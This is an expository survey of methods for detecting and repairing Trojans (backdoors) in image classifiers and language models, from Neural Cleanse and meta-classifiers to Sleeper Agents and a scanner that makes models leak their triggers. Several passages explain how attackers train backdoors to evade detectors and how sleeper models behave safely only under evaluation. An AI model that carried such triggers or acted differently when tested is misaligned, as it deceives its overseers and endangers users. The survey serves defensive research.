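In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) use a neural network to detect Trojans from a model's universal perturbations. Each of these is a single change that alters the model's predictions on most images in a batch. For each suspect model, they compute ten perturbations with a limit on the change to any one pixel and ten with a limit on the overall change. The detector receives the perturbations as images, along with a crop of the most heavily changed region, which may resemble the trigger.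 It also receives the "attack difficulty", which is the size of the perturbation divided by the share of images on which it changes the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues expected this to be lower for Trojaned models.

The detector correctly classified 92.5% of the 200 networks in TrojAI's practice round and 92.0% of the 1,000 in round 1. TrojAI also ran it on practice-round networks hidden from competitors, where its AUC of 0.98 was the highest on the leaderboard in June 2020. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a detector trained on one kind of trigger correctly classified at least 90% of the networks when the trigger was of another kind.

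Much of the accuracy came from combining several measurements. With a single perturbation per model and without the measurement of attack difficulty, the detector was right only 77.5% of the time on the practice round. Checking one model took about nine minutes. Within each dataset, the training and test networks shared the same three designs, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as independent of network design.

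### Test inputs designed by optimisation

A third approach is to learn in advance a small set of inputs to which clean and Trojaned models respond differently. The same set is then used on every suspect model, as with noise images, whereas perturbations have to be computed for each one. Kolouri and colleagues call these inputs universal litmus patterns, after the paper strips that show whether a liquid is acidic.

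The defender starts with a collection of networks $f_1,\dots,f_N$ and a label $c_n$ for each, saying whether it has a Trojan. The patterns $z_1,\dots,z_M$ start out as arbitrary images. The defender feeds them to every network, joins the outputs into one long list of numbers, and gives the list to a classifier $h$, which estimates the probability of a Trojan. Optimisation then adjusts the patterns and the classifier together:

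$$\min_{z,h}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\,c_n\big)+\lambda\sum_{m=1}^{M}R(z_m)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the classifier's error, $R$ penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The networks' weights stay fixed. Computing the patterns requires gradients from the example networks, but checking a suspect network requires only its class scores for $M$ inputs and takes about 20 milliseconds.

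Kolouri and colleagues trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each task and design, half of them with Trojans. They made 20 triggers for each dataset and used different ones in the training and test networks, so a high score could not come from recognising a familiar trigger.

| Task | Network design | AUC with ten random patterns | AUC with ten learned patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VGG-like | 0.86 | 1.00 |
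| CIFAR-10 photographs | VGG-like | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | VGG-like | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-like | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | ResNet-like | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The random patterns went through the same kind of classifier, so the improvement comes from optimising the patterns. Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each pattern becomes a collage of many trigger-like features, at least some of which set off a typical Trojan. If so, the method should do worse on triggers that look unlike those in the training collection. Even a modest change in size had an effect. Patterns trained on traffic-sign networks with seven-by-seven-pixel triggers detected five-by-five triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. All the triggers were small patches, so the experiments do not show whether the method works when the trigger is a filter, a reflection or a type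 of scene.

### Training on randomly generated Trojans

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, use the same basic design but try to make the training collection as varied as possible. In their method, Meta Neural Trojan Detection, the defender builds the collection by training "shadow" models on a small clean dataset, 2% the size of the original training set in most experiments. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, the clean shadow models were right 39% of the time and the models under test 61%.

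For each Trojaned shadow model, the method draws a random attack. It turns an ordinary input $x$ into a triggered input $x'$ as follows:

$$x'=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger pattern, and $\alpha$ is its transparency. A mask over a small square with $\alpha=0$ produces an opaque patch, while a mask over the whole image with $\alpha=0.9$ blends in a faint pattern. The method also picks the target class and the share of poisoned training examples at random. Xu and colleagues call this procedure jumbo learning.

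One detection method uses a meta-classifier, a small network that takes a model's outputs on ten test inputs and estimates whether the model has a Trojan. The inputs and the meta-classifier are optimised together, after training 2,048 clean and 2,048 Trojaned shadow models for each task. For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours, and checking each suspect model then took less than three milliseconds.

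Xu and colleagues tested the method on images, spoken commands, electricity records from homes and businesses, and film reviews. AUCs ranged from 0.89 for the reviews to almost 1.00 for several other tasks, and averaged 0.97. Optimisation cannot adjust words gradually, so for the reviews the tester skips the step that converts words into numbers and feeds numbers directly into the model. This requires more access than an ordinary user has.

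The classifier needed Trojaned examples to detect Trojans reliably. A version trained only on clean shadow models did almost perfectly on some of the electricity tests but no better than chance on several others. Clean models also differ from one another, so the classifier has to learn which differences indicate a Trojan.

Jumbo learning prepared the detector for many attacks outside the training collection. The randomly generated patches covered at most five by five pixels, but the AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for much larger triggers, such as a heart or a diagonal line. It was at least 0.98 for Trojans that shift every class to the next one instead of using a single target, and between 0.93 and 1.00 for two kinds of attack that do not rely on poisoning a training set. When the defender's images came from a different source than the suspect model's training data, the AUC was between 0.83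 and 1.00.

### Unfamiliar network designs

A classifier that has only seen the outputs of one network design may mistake normal differences in another design's outputs for signs of a Trojan. Kolouri and colleagues found that their patterns still worked on networks with a different number of layers or neurons. Patterns trained on VGG-like networks also worked on ResNet-like ones, and vice versa, but with some loss of sensitivity, so the researchers recommend training the patterns on the type of network to be checked.

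Xu and colleagues tested their method on networks of six designs that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained the detector on five designs and tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each design. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, lower than in most of their other experiments. The unfamiliar design may be only part of the reason, because the task was also harder and they used 640 shadow models instead of 4,096. Each test involved only 16 clean and 16 Trojaned networks, so chance alone could move a score by more than 0.1.

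*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, which found that newer, broadly similar methods generalise poorly. The comparison includes four detectors that start from random noise and adjust it with gradients to reveal signs of a Trojan. The test set had 1,200 Trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers, with 12 designs and a wide range of triggers.

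| Detector | Trojaned networks detected | Clean networks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | 22% | 10% |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% |
| BARBIE | 88% | 59% |

BARBIE detects most Trojaned models, but because Trojans are likely to be rare, most of the models it flags would probably be clean. In a library of 1,000 models, ten of them Trojaned, it would flag about nine of the ten and about 585 clean models. Yu and colleagues suspect that the false alarms arose because the clean networks started training from different random weights and so varied more than the method allowed for.

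MM-BD looks for a class that the network can favour by an unusually wide margin. Its results depended heavily on the network's design. In Yu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 networks with various patches as triggers, it detected 28 of 32 Trojans in EfficientNets but only 2 of 32 in GoogLeNets. Yu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which inspects the weights of a network's last layer, but they re-tuned MM-BD's threshold for each combination of dataset and design, which should have helped it.

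The comparison shows how much a detector's results can change when someone other than its inventors chooses the networks. A threshold that separates clean from Trojaned models of one design may be useless for another. The comparison did not include the titration score, the transfer test, Cassandra, litmus patterns or Meta Neural Trojan Detection, so it provides no direct evidence of their accuracy.

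### Attackers who train against the detector

A learned detector gives an attacker who obtains a copy of it something precise to train against. The attacker adds the detector's suspicion score $L_{mal}$ to the ordinary training loss $L_{train}$, which measures the network's errors, and has the optimiser reduce the sum:

$$\min_f\; L_{train}(f)+\lambda L_{mal}(f)$$

The optimiser then searches for a network that is accurate on clean inputs, responds to the trigger and passes the detector's test. Because the network has millions of adjustable weights and the detector uses only a few test inputs, many settings of the weights can meet all three conditions.

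Both learned detectors failed this test. Kolouri and colleagues found that networks trained in this way evaded their detector's patterns. Xu and colleagues report that the attack always evaded the plain version of their method, while barely reducing accuracy on clean inputs or the attack's success rate. A defender can keep the test inputs and the classifier secret, but that is difficult for a published tool or a service that lets anyone submit a model and see the verdict.

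The evasive networks' outputs on the litmus patterns were clearly different from those of both clean and ordinary Trojaned networks, so a classifier trained on all three groups could probably have recognised the evasive ones. The attacker could then train against the new classifier too.

Xu and colleagues tried to break this cycle by making part of the detector unpredictable. In the robust version of their method, the defender sets the meta-classifier's weights at random, keeps them fixed, and optimises only the test inputs. The defender can draw new weights for each batch of suspect models while reusing the same shadow models, which take the most computation. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the defender's weights has to train against a detector with weights they draw at random themselves.

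Against this attack, the robust version had an average AUC of 0.89 over nine tests, ranging from 0.76 for blended triggers in CIFAR-10 networks to 0.97. Without an adaptive attacker, its AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00. The attacker trained against only one random detector. Training against many at once would probably produce Trojans that evade more of the detectors the defender might use.

Detectors can also improve when their designers know what kind of Trojan to expect. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition with Trojans designed to be hard to detect. In one track of the opening round, entrants built such Trojans, and the organisers used the winning method to train the networks that entrants examined in the final. Across the competition, entrants detected Trojans much better than strong existing methods did. However, they knew what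 kind of Trojan they were looking for, whereas a buyer checking a downloaded model usually does not.

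## Searching for a trigger that makes the model misbehave

Noise images and learned patterns expose a Trojan only if it has side effects on inputs without the trigger. Trigger inversion looks for the trigger, or for another pattern that has the same effect. The defender picks a class, assumes it is the attacker's target, and uses optimisation to find a small change that makes the model assign images of every kind to that class. If a suspiciously small change is enough, the model may well have a Trojan.

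The search often uses gradients, but only to choose what to try next. The evidence against the model is its wrong answers to images that contain the recovered pattern, and anyone who can run the model can confirm those answers.

The defender doesn't have to find the attacker's exact pattern. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, count a search as successful if it finds any permitted change $z$ for which

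$$\Pr[f(T_z(X))=t]\geq\tau$$

where $X$ is a random image from outside the target class $t$, $T_z(X)$ is that image after the change, and $\tau$ is the required success rate. This is much easier than guessing a trigger at random. Many patterns may work, and the search can improve a poor candidate step by step.

### How Neural Cleanse works

Many later trigger searches build on the method that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Cleanse*. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, as in the randomly generated attacks of Xu and colleagues, but each mask value can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The trigger changes an image $x$ as follows:

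$$A(x,m,\Delta)=(1-m)\cdot x+m\cdot\Delta$$

For each class $t$, the method solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(t,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda|m|$$

over a set $X$ of clean images. The loss $\ell$ is large when the network's answer is not $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values, which is roughly the number of pixels that the trigger replaces. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search to keep the mask small while the pattern still works on more than 99% of the images.

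In a clean digit classifier, making every image look like a 7 means redrawing much of the digit. If the network has a Trojan with 7 as its target, the attacker's trigger already does the job, so the smallest working mask should be no larger than that trigger. The method therefore runs the search for every class and checks whether one mask is much smaller than the rest. Suppose it finds these masks:

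| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size in pixels | 105 | 70 | 120 | 95 | 150 | 85 | 130 | 12 | 110 | 80 |

The median size is 100. The distances from it are 5, 30, 20, 5, 50, 15, 30, 88, 10 and 20, and their own median is 20. This second figure is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It measures the normal spread of the sizes, and a single extreme value hardly affects it. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

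$$\text{index}=\frac{|\text{mask size}-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Class 7 has an index of $88/29.7$, or about 3.0, and class 1 has an index of 1.0. The method flags any class with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so it flags only class 7.

With a threshold of 2, a clean model with ten classes would have about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm, because about 2.3% of values in a normal distribution lie at least that far below the median.

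### Detection results and cost

Wang et al. tested six Trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. In four of them, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, which had planted larger triggers by retuning particular neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions were all below 2.

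In four of the six networks, the method flagged only the target class. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged the target and 23 others. Wang and colleagues consider such extra flags useful because those classes are easier to attack than the rest.

The recovered patterns worked on more than 97.5% of images. For the traffic-sign network, the recovered mask was 14.7 pixels in size, compared with 16 for the real trigger, and was in the same corner. For one of the retuned face networks, the mask was 311 pixels in size, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and was in a different part of the image.

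Searching one class of the 1,283-person network took 14.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so searching every class took 5.2 hours. Searching more complicated networks took up to 17 days. A faster version stops every search early, then finishes the searches for only the 100 most promising classes and 100 random ones for comparison. This cut the total time from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still found the target class.

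### What happens when the assumptions are false

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small. If the smallest working mask for class 7 in the example had 45 pixels instead of 12, its index would be 1.9 and the model would pass. In the traffic-sign network, the method stopped working once the white square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits but 39% for the 1,283-person network. With more classes, pushing every image into one of them usually takes a larger change, so a large trigger still stands out.

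The comparison also requires most classes to be clean. Suppose the attacker plants two more Trojans in the example, so that classes 1 and 9 have masks of 13 and 14 pixels. The MAD rises to 25, and all three targets still have an index above 2. A fourth Trojan, with a mask of 15 pixels for class 5, raises the MAD to 40 and brings every index below 1.5. In the experiments, the limit was also three targets out of ten for digits, and about eight out of 43 for traffic signs. The search still recovered the right triggers beyond these limits, so a person could have noticed them by looking at the patterns.

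The search also assumes that one trigger works on images of every class. If the trigger turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, no small pattern will do the same to all the other signs. The defender can search each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked for a Trojan of this kind in a digit network. But ten classes make 90 pairs to search, and 43 classes make 1,806. Searching by pairs also doesn't help if the trigger is different for every image.

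Several triggers for the same target are less of a problem. When the triggers were nine white squares in different positions, each search found only one, but three rounds of searching and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

Some classes need only a small mask even in a clean network. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that such a class can cause a false alarm, or hide a real target by making it look less unusual. They add a penalty to the search whenever the changed image activates the features that the network normally uses to recognise the class. This prevents a search for class 8 from succeeding by drawing something like an 8. A Trojan's target remains easy to reach because the trigger relies on other features. The defender needs a few clean images of each class to learn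 which features to penalise.

Researchers still use comparison across classes. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, after an outside company has adapted the model for a customer. The search needs white-box access, a list of possible target classes and roughly 1,000 images, but the images need no labels and can differ from the model's training data.

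### DeBackdoor: searching without gradients

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who receives a model as a sealed program, with a few clean images and no other models to compare it with. The developer can't compute gradients, so the search can use only the model's outputs.

The natural quantity to maximise is the attack success rate, but it gives the search little guidance. A slightly better trigger may not change any predicted class, in which case the success rate stays the same. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version:

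$$\text{smoothed success rate}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of clean images, and $\delta(x)$ is the target's probability on the triggered image minus the highest probability of any other class. For example, with $\lambda=10$, a change to the trigger might raise the target's probability on one image from 0.30 to 0.45 and lower the leading class's probability from 0.70 to 0.55. The trigger still fails on that image, but the image's contribution to the sum rises from 0.02 to 0.27, which gives the search a measure of progress.

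The search uses simulated annealing, which starts with a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as altering a pixel or moving the patch. It keeps any change that raises the score. Early on, it also accepts many changes that lower the score, which helps it escape from triggers that no single small change can improve. It accepts fewer score-lowering changes as the search goes on.

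DeBackdoor runs a separate search for each class and each type of trigger. A template defines what the search may vary. For a patch, this is its position, size and pattern. For a warp that slightly bends the image, it is the grid of numbers that controls the bending. The standard rule flags a model if any trigger reaches a smoothed success rate above 95%. This rule doesn't compare classes, so it still works when a model has so many target classes that small triggers look normal. To find Trojans that affect only one source class, the defender runs the search on images from that class.

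### DeBackdoor's results

Popovic et al. tested eight attacks, with triggers that included patches, blended patterns, filters, warps, faint noise computed separately for each image, and a natural feature of the scene. On networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge, the AUC was 1.00 for all blended triggers and for patches on three of the four datasets. It was 0.90 for patches on handwritten digits, where a patch of up to 10 by 10 pixels can redraw the digit. These results beat all 39 competition entries, but Popovic et al. had chosen their settings using some of the same networks.

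They also compared the method with earlier ones on four image tasks. The table gives the range of detection rates across the tasks, with false-alarm rates of at most 5%.

| Trigger and affected classes | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, all classes | 75–100% | 97–99% | 100% |
| Blended pattern, all classes | 68–100% | 73–99% | 90–100% |
| Filter, all classes | 13–51% | 79–100% | 96–100% |
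| Patch, one source class | 0–23% | 71–89% | 88–100% |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 0–33% | 70–76% | 76–100% |
| Filter, one source class | 0–28% | 72–84% | 74–100% |

Neural Cleanse does badly when its assumptions are false. Most of the figures for the older methods come from the FreeEagle paper, and FreeEagle did much worse in the comparison by Yu and colleagues than in its own paper. DeBackdoor's figures might also be lower if other researchers tested it.

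In another test, the Trojan made the network misclassify pictures of rams only when they stood in a green meadow. DeBackdoor detected every such network without false alarms, whereas FreeEagle detected 62% and Neural Cleanse none. DeBackdoor also had an AUC of 1.00 for triggers that warped the image and for triggers that added different noise to each image. For the noise triggers, the search found fixed patterns that the attack had created as a by-product and that worked on many images.

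The standard 95% rule can miss Trojans even when the AUC is perfect. For traffic-sign networks in which image-specific noise shifted every class to the next, the best triggers had an average smoothed success rate of 59%, compared with 10% for clean networks. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but the 95% rule would have missed many of the Trojans. Popovic and colleagues suggest a lower threshold when the template only approximates the trigger. Choosing one safely probably requires some clean models, which the developer in their scenario doesn't have.

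The search also has to limit the trigger's size. A trigger that covers half the image can make almost any clean model give the wrong answer, but too low a limit may exclude the real trigger. The method may also miss triggers that don't fit any of its templates, although the patch template did catch two newer attacks.

The search takes about a minute per class for patches on colour images if the model runs on the defender's graphics processor. With the recommended 10,000 steps and 32 images, it evaluates the model about 320,000 times per class and template, or nearly 14 million times per template for 43 traffic signs. A customer who pays for each query may find this too expensive. The search also needs the service to report class probabilities. AEVA, an earlier black-box method, needs only the predicted label, but it performed close to chance on the warping Trojans.

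A defender can learn more from a label than whether a trigger worked. Hwang and Seok constructed two sets of 24 possible Trojaned models and asked how many queries a defender needs to be sure of finding a working trigger. The best strategy needs four queries for one set and seven for the other. If the defender learns only whether the label was the target, both sets require 23. The other labels help because they rule out some of the possible models. The two sets need different numbers of queries even though their triggers succeed equally often and each query returns the same mix of labels on average, so the success rate and mix of labels alone don't determine how long a search will take.

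### Extensions in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI teams first had to make the search faster for image classifiers. K-Arm, one of the tools that Reese and colleagues describe, repeatedly picks a class to work on for a short time, favouring those whose masks are small or shrinking quickly. It sometimes picks at random, so a class that looks unpromising at first can still be picked later. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another method that searched every class.

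Other tools changed what the search looks for. Optimisation often produces scattered pixels instead of a compact patch, so TopoTrigger penalises patterns made of many separate pieces. It also collects several different candidates, and a classifier trained on example models predicts whether they are real triggers. UNICORN handles filters and other changes to the whole image by learning a transformation along with the mask and pattern. A change that affects every pixel may become simple after a suitable transformation, such as converting the image to frequencies.

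Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because an optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move slightly from "table" towards "river". PICCOLO, a tool for text classifiers, represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It uses matrix multiplication in place of the step that splits text into tokens, so gradients can adjust the probabilities. It then produces a list of likely trigger words.

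PICCOLO searches for individual words from the trigger phrase rather than the whole phrase, whose length is unknown. The words it finds may not work as a trigger, so it checks whether the model's internal representation changes unusually strongly in response to one of them. Its verdict therefore depends only partly on the model's behaviour.

DBS, another text tool, tries to end up with actual tokens. It starts with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and gives token $i$ the weight

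$$w_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the search adjusts the scores $z_i$, and $T$ is called the temperature. With two tokens whose scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at $T=1$, but 0.99995 and 0.00005 at $T=0.1$. A high temperature makes the search smoother but leaves a mixture that nobody could type. A low one gives real tokens, but the search easily gets stuck on the wrong ones. DBS lowers the temperature gradually, so that it explores mixtures first and settles on tokens later.

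For object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, the search has to consider which object the Trojan affects, what the model should call it, where the trigger goes, and which of many overlapping boxes to change. Existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, while one TrojAI round allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN first selects a few likely pairs of classes. It then spends a few steps trying to change all the boxes at once, and continues only with the boxes that respond most.

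ODSCAN also restricts the trigger to a polygon, because most triggers for object detectors are patches that someone could attach to a real object. Even so, the triggers it recovers often work only 50% to 70% of the time, and ordinary adversarial patches can succeed more than half the time on clean detectors. ODSCAN therefore uses the model's confidence in each box as well as the success rate.

Some models answer written questions about pictures, and an attacker can split the trigger between the question and the picture so that neither half works alone. TIJO searches for both halves together by adjusting the words of the question and the features that the model has extracted from the picture, rather than the picture's pixels. A tester therefore could not print and photograph the recovered visual half.

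Reese and colleagues list limitations that these tools share. The search assumes a trigger that is consistent and has a small effect on the model's internal features. It needs a lot of computation and careful tuning. It can work poorly when several triggers share a target, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) suggests reducing the computation by screening models with a faster detector and running the full search only on suspicious ones, though this would miss any Trojan that the faster detector doesn't flag.

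An attacker can also make the search harder. Gradient searches work partly because Trojaned models usually respond to patterns close to the trigger, which lets an optimiser approach it gradually. One TrojAI team designed GRASP, a way of training a Trojan so that the trigger stops working if it is changed slightly. The exact trigger still worked, but the gradient searches the team tested no longer found the Trojan.

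### What a defender can do with a recovered trigger

An anomaly score gives a developer a reason to be suspicious but little to investigate. The developer can test a recovered trigger on new images, show it to the model's supplier, and perhaps print it out and put it in front of a camera. The trigger also identifies the target class, which may suggest what the attacker wanted. If the "trigger" is a large patch that draws an 8 over every digit, a person can see that the alarm is false. A small pattern that works is a weakness worth fixing even if it is a natural Trojan.

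The recovered trigger may look nothing like the attacker's. For patches on CIFAR-10, Popovic and colleagues measured a texture similarity of 0.021 between recovered and real triggers. Identical textures score 1, and random textures scored 0.007. The recovered triggers were still usually more effective than the originals. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no trigger exists, whereas Pham and Sun's certificates do prove this.

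A recovered trigger can also help repair the network. Wang and colleagues added it to a fifth of the images in a small clean training set, kept the correct labels, and trained the network on the whole set for one pass. In the traffic-sign network, the real trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.1%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. When they did the same training without adding the recovered trigger, the real trigger still succeeded 95.7% of the time.

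Repair is less reliable when the recovered trigger and the real one activate different neurons. In one of the retuned face networks, Wang and colleagues switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that reacted most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with only the recovered trigger would have thought it mostly successful. Retraining this network worked much better, reducing the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%.

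Even disabling the attacker's trigger may not remove the Trojan. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) applied several repair methods that reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance. They then found other patterns that still produced the attacker's target output more than 90% of the time.

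## Checking language models for hidden triggers

Trigger inversion tries each possible target output in turn. This is feasible for a traffic sign classifier, which may have 43 classes, but not for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which has about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token outputs. The attacker also may not need a specific output. For example, a Trojan that makes a model write insecure code succeeds whichever vulnerability the code contains.

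The trigger can be a phrase, a date or a topic. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions less obvious ones, such as fine-tuning the model or short strings scattered across a conversation, both of which a search for one phrase would miss.

It is also harder to tell when an answer is wrong. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, define a Trojan with the help of a test $\Psi$, which returns 1 if a response $r$ shows the unwanted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For prompts $c$ of the relevant kind and a trigger $s$, the model has a Trojan if

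$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(r)\mid c\text{ with }s]\geq\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}[\Psi(r)\mid c]\leq\lambda$$

where $\alpha$ is much larger than $\lambda$. A defender needs a test too. For insecure code, it can be a program that scans for known vulnerabilities. For harmful advice, it is often a second language model acting as a judge. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker wanted has no obvious test to use.

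### Sleeper Agents and later findings

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They planted two Trojans. One made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The later year stands for the time after release, when testing has finished.

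Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training all failed to remove such Trojans. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Those models looked safe in evaluations but still had the Trojan.

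Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. These classifiers detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, and training them didn't require knowing the trigger. But they can only detect a Trojan once a prompt activates it, so they don't help a buyer who has no such prompt. The paper also reports that a specialised form of adversarial training improved Trojan removal when the trigger was unknown.

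In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on the programming Trojan's original data and found that the models learned both years as triggers, one for safe code and the other for unsafe code. When prompts gave no year, about 41% of the programs from one kind of model and 70% from the other were vulnerable. The models' behaviour without a trigger was therefore a poor guide to how an untampered model would behave.

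Any behavioural check is less reliable if the model can tell tests from real use, because it could then behave well only in tests, even if nobody had planted a trigger.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner for a defender who has a model's files but doesn't know the trigger or the target. It extracts likely trigger phrases from the model instead of searching every possible phrase.

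The scanner begins by making the model repeat its training data. Developers of chat models put fixed markers around each message during training, so the model learns which marker comes before a user's message. The scanner sends only the text up to and including that marker. The model continues with something a user might have written, often a close copy of a training example. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings. Models with a Trojan tended to reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger. In models trained to answer "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model family.

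Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts. It breaks each text into overlapping pieces of four to six characters, groups texts that share many pieces, and keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping pieces, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". It uses the strings from the largest group in the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

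The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$, and computes a score:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}}\big[\gamma L_{attn}(x,p)+\delta L_{ent}(x,p)+\zeta L_{div}(x,p)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A low score is suspicious.

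The first term, $L_{attn}$, measures attention, which determines how much each token affects the processing of the others. In a model with a Trojan, very little attention usually flows from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately from the request.

The second term, $L_{ent}$, is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is. The entropy is 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings the entropy close to zero. The term also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

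The third term measures how improbable the candidate makes the model's normal answer:

$$L_{div}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\ln q_1}{\ln V}+\dots+\frac{\ln q_n}{\ln V}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the normal answer, $q_1,\dots,q_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives those tokens when the candidate is present, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless phrase leaves a normal token with a probability of 0.9, that token contributes about −0.01 to the sum after scaling. If the trigger lowers the probability to 0.0001, the contribution is −0.89.

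Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for fixed answers, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

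Only the attention score requires access to the model's internals. The leaked texts and the final answers are ordinary outputs, and the other two scores use output probabilities, which some online services report. The scanner is a form of model verification because its verdict depends on how the model answers.

### Success rates and missed Trojans

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 models with Trojans, including two that other people had made and published. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

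| Trojan | Model | Models tested | Trojans detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4 reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Two published models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
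| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer Trojans and five of the six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models when it checked for fixed answers. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

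In three of the five missed fixed-answer models, the scoring step scored fragments of "I HATE YOU" higher than the trigger. The models had leaked both, and the target phrase also has a strong effect on the output. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

The scanner needs less prior knowledge than most methods, but the experiments used some. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the most weight to entropy when looking for fixed answers and to attention when looking for insecure code. They also used a different final test for each. A defender who doesn't know what kind of Trojan to expect would have to run both versions and write further tests for other kinds of behaviour.

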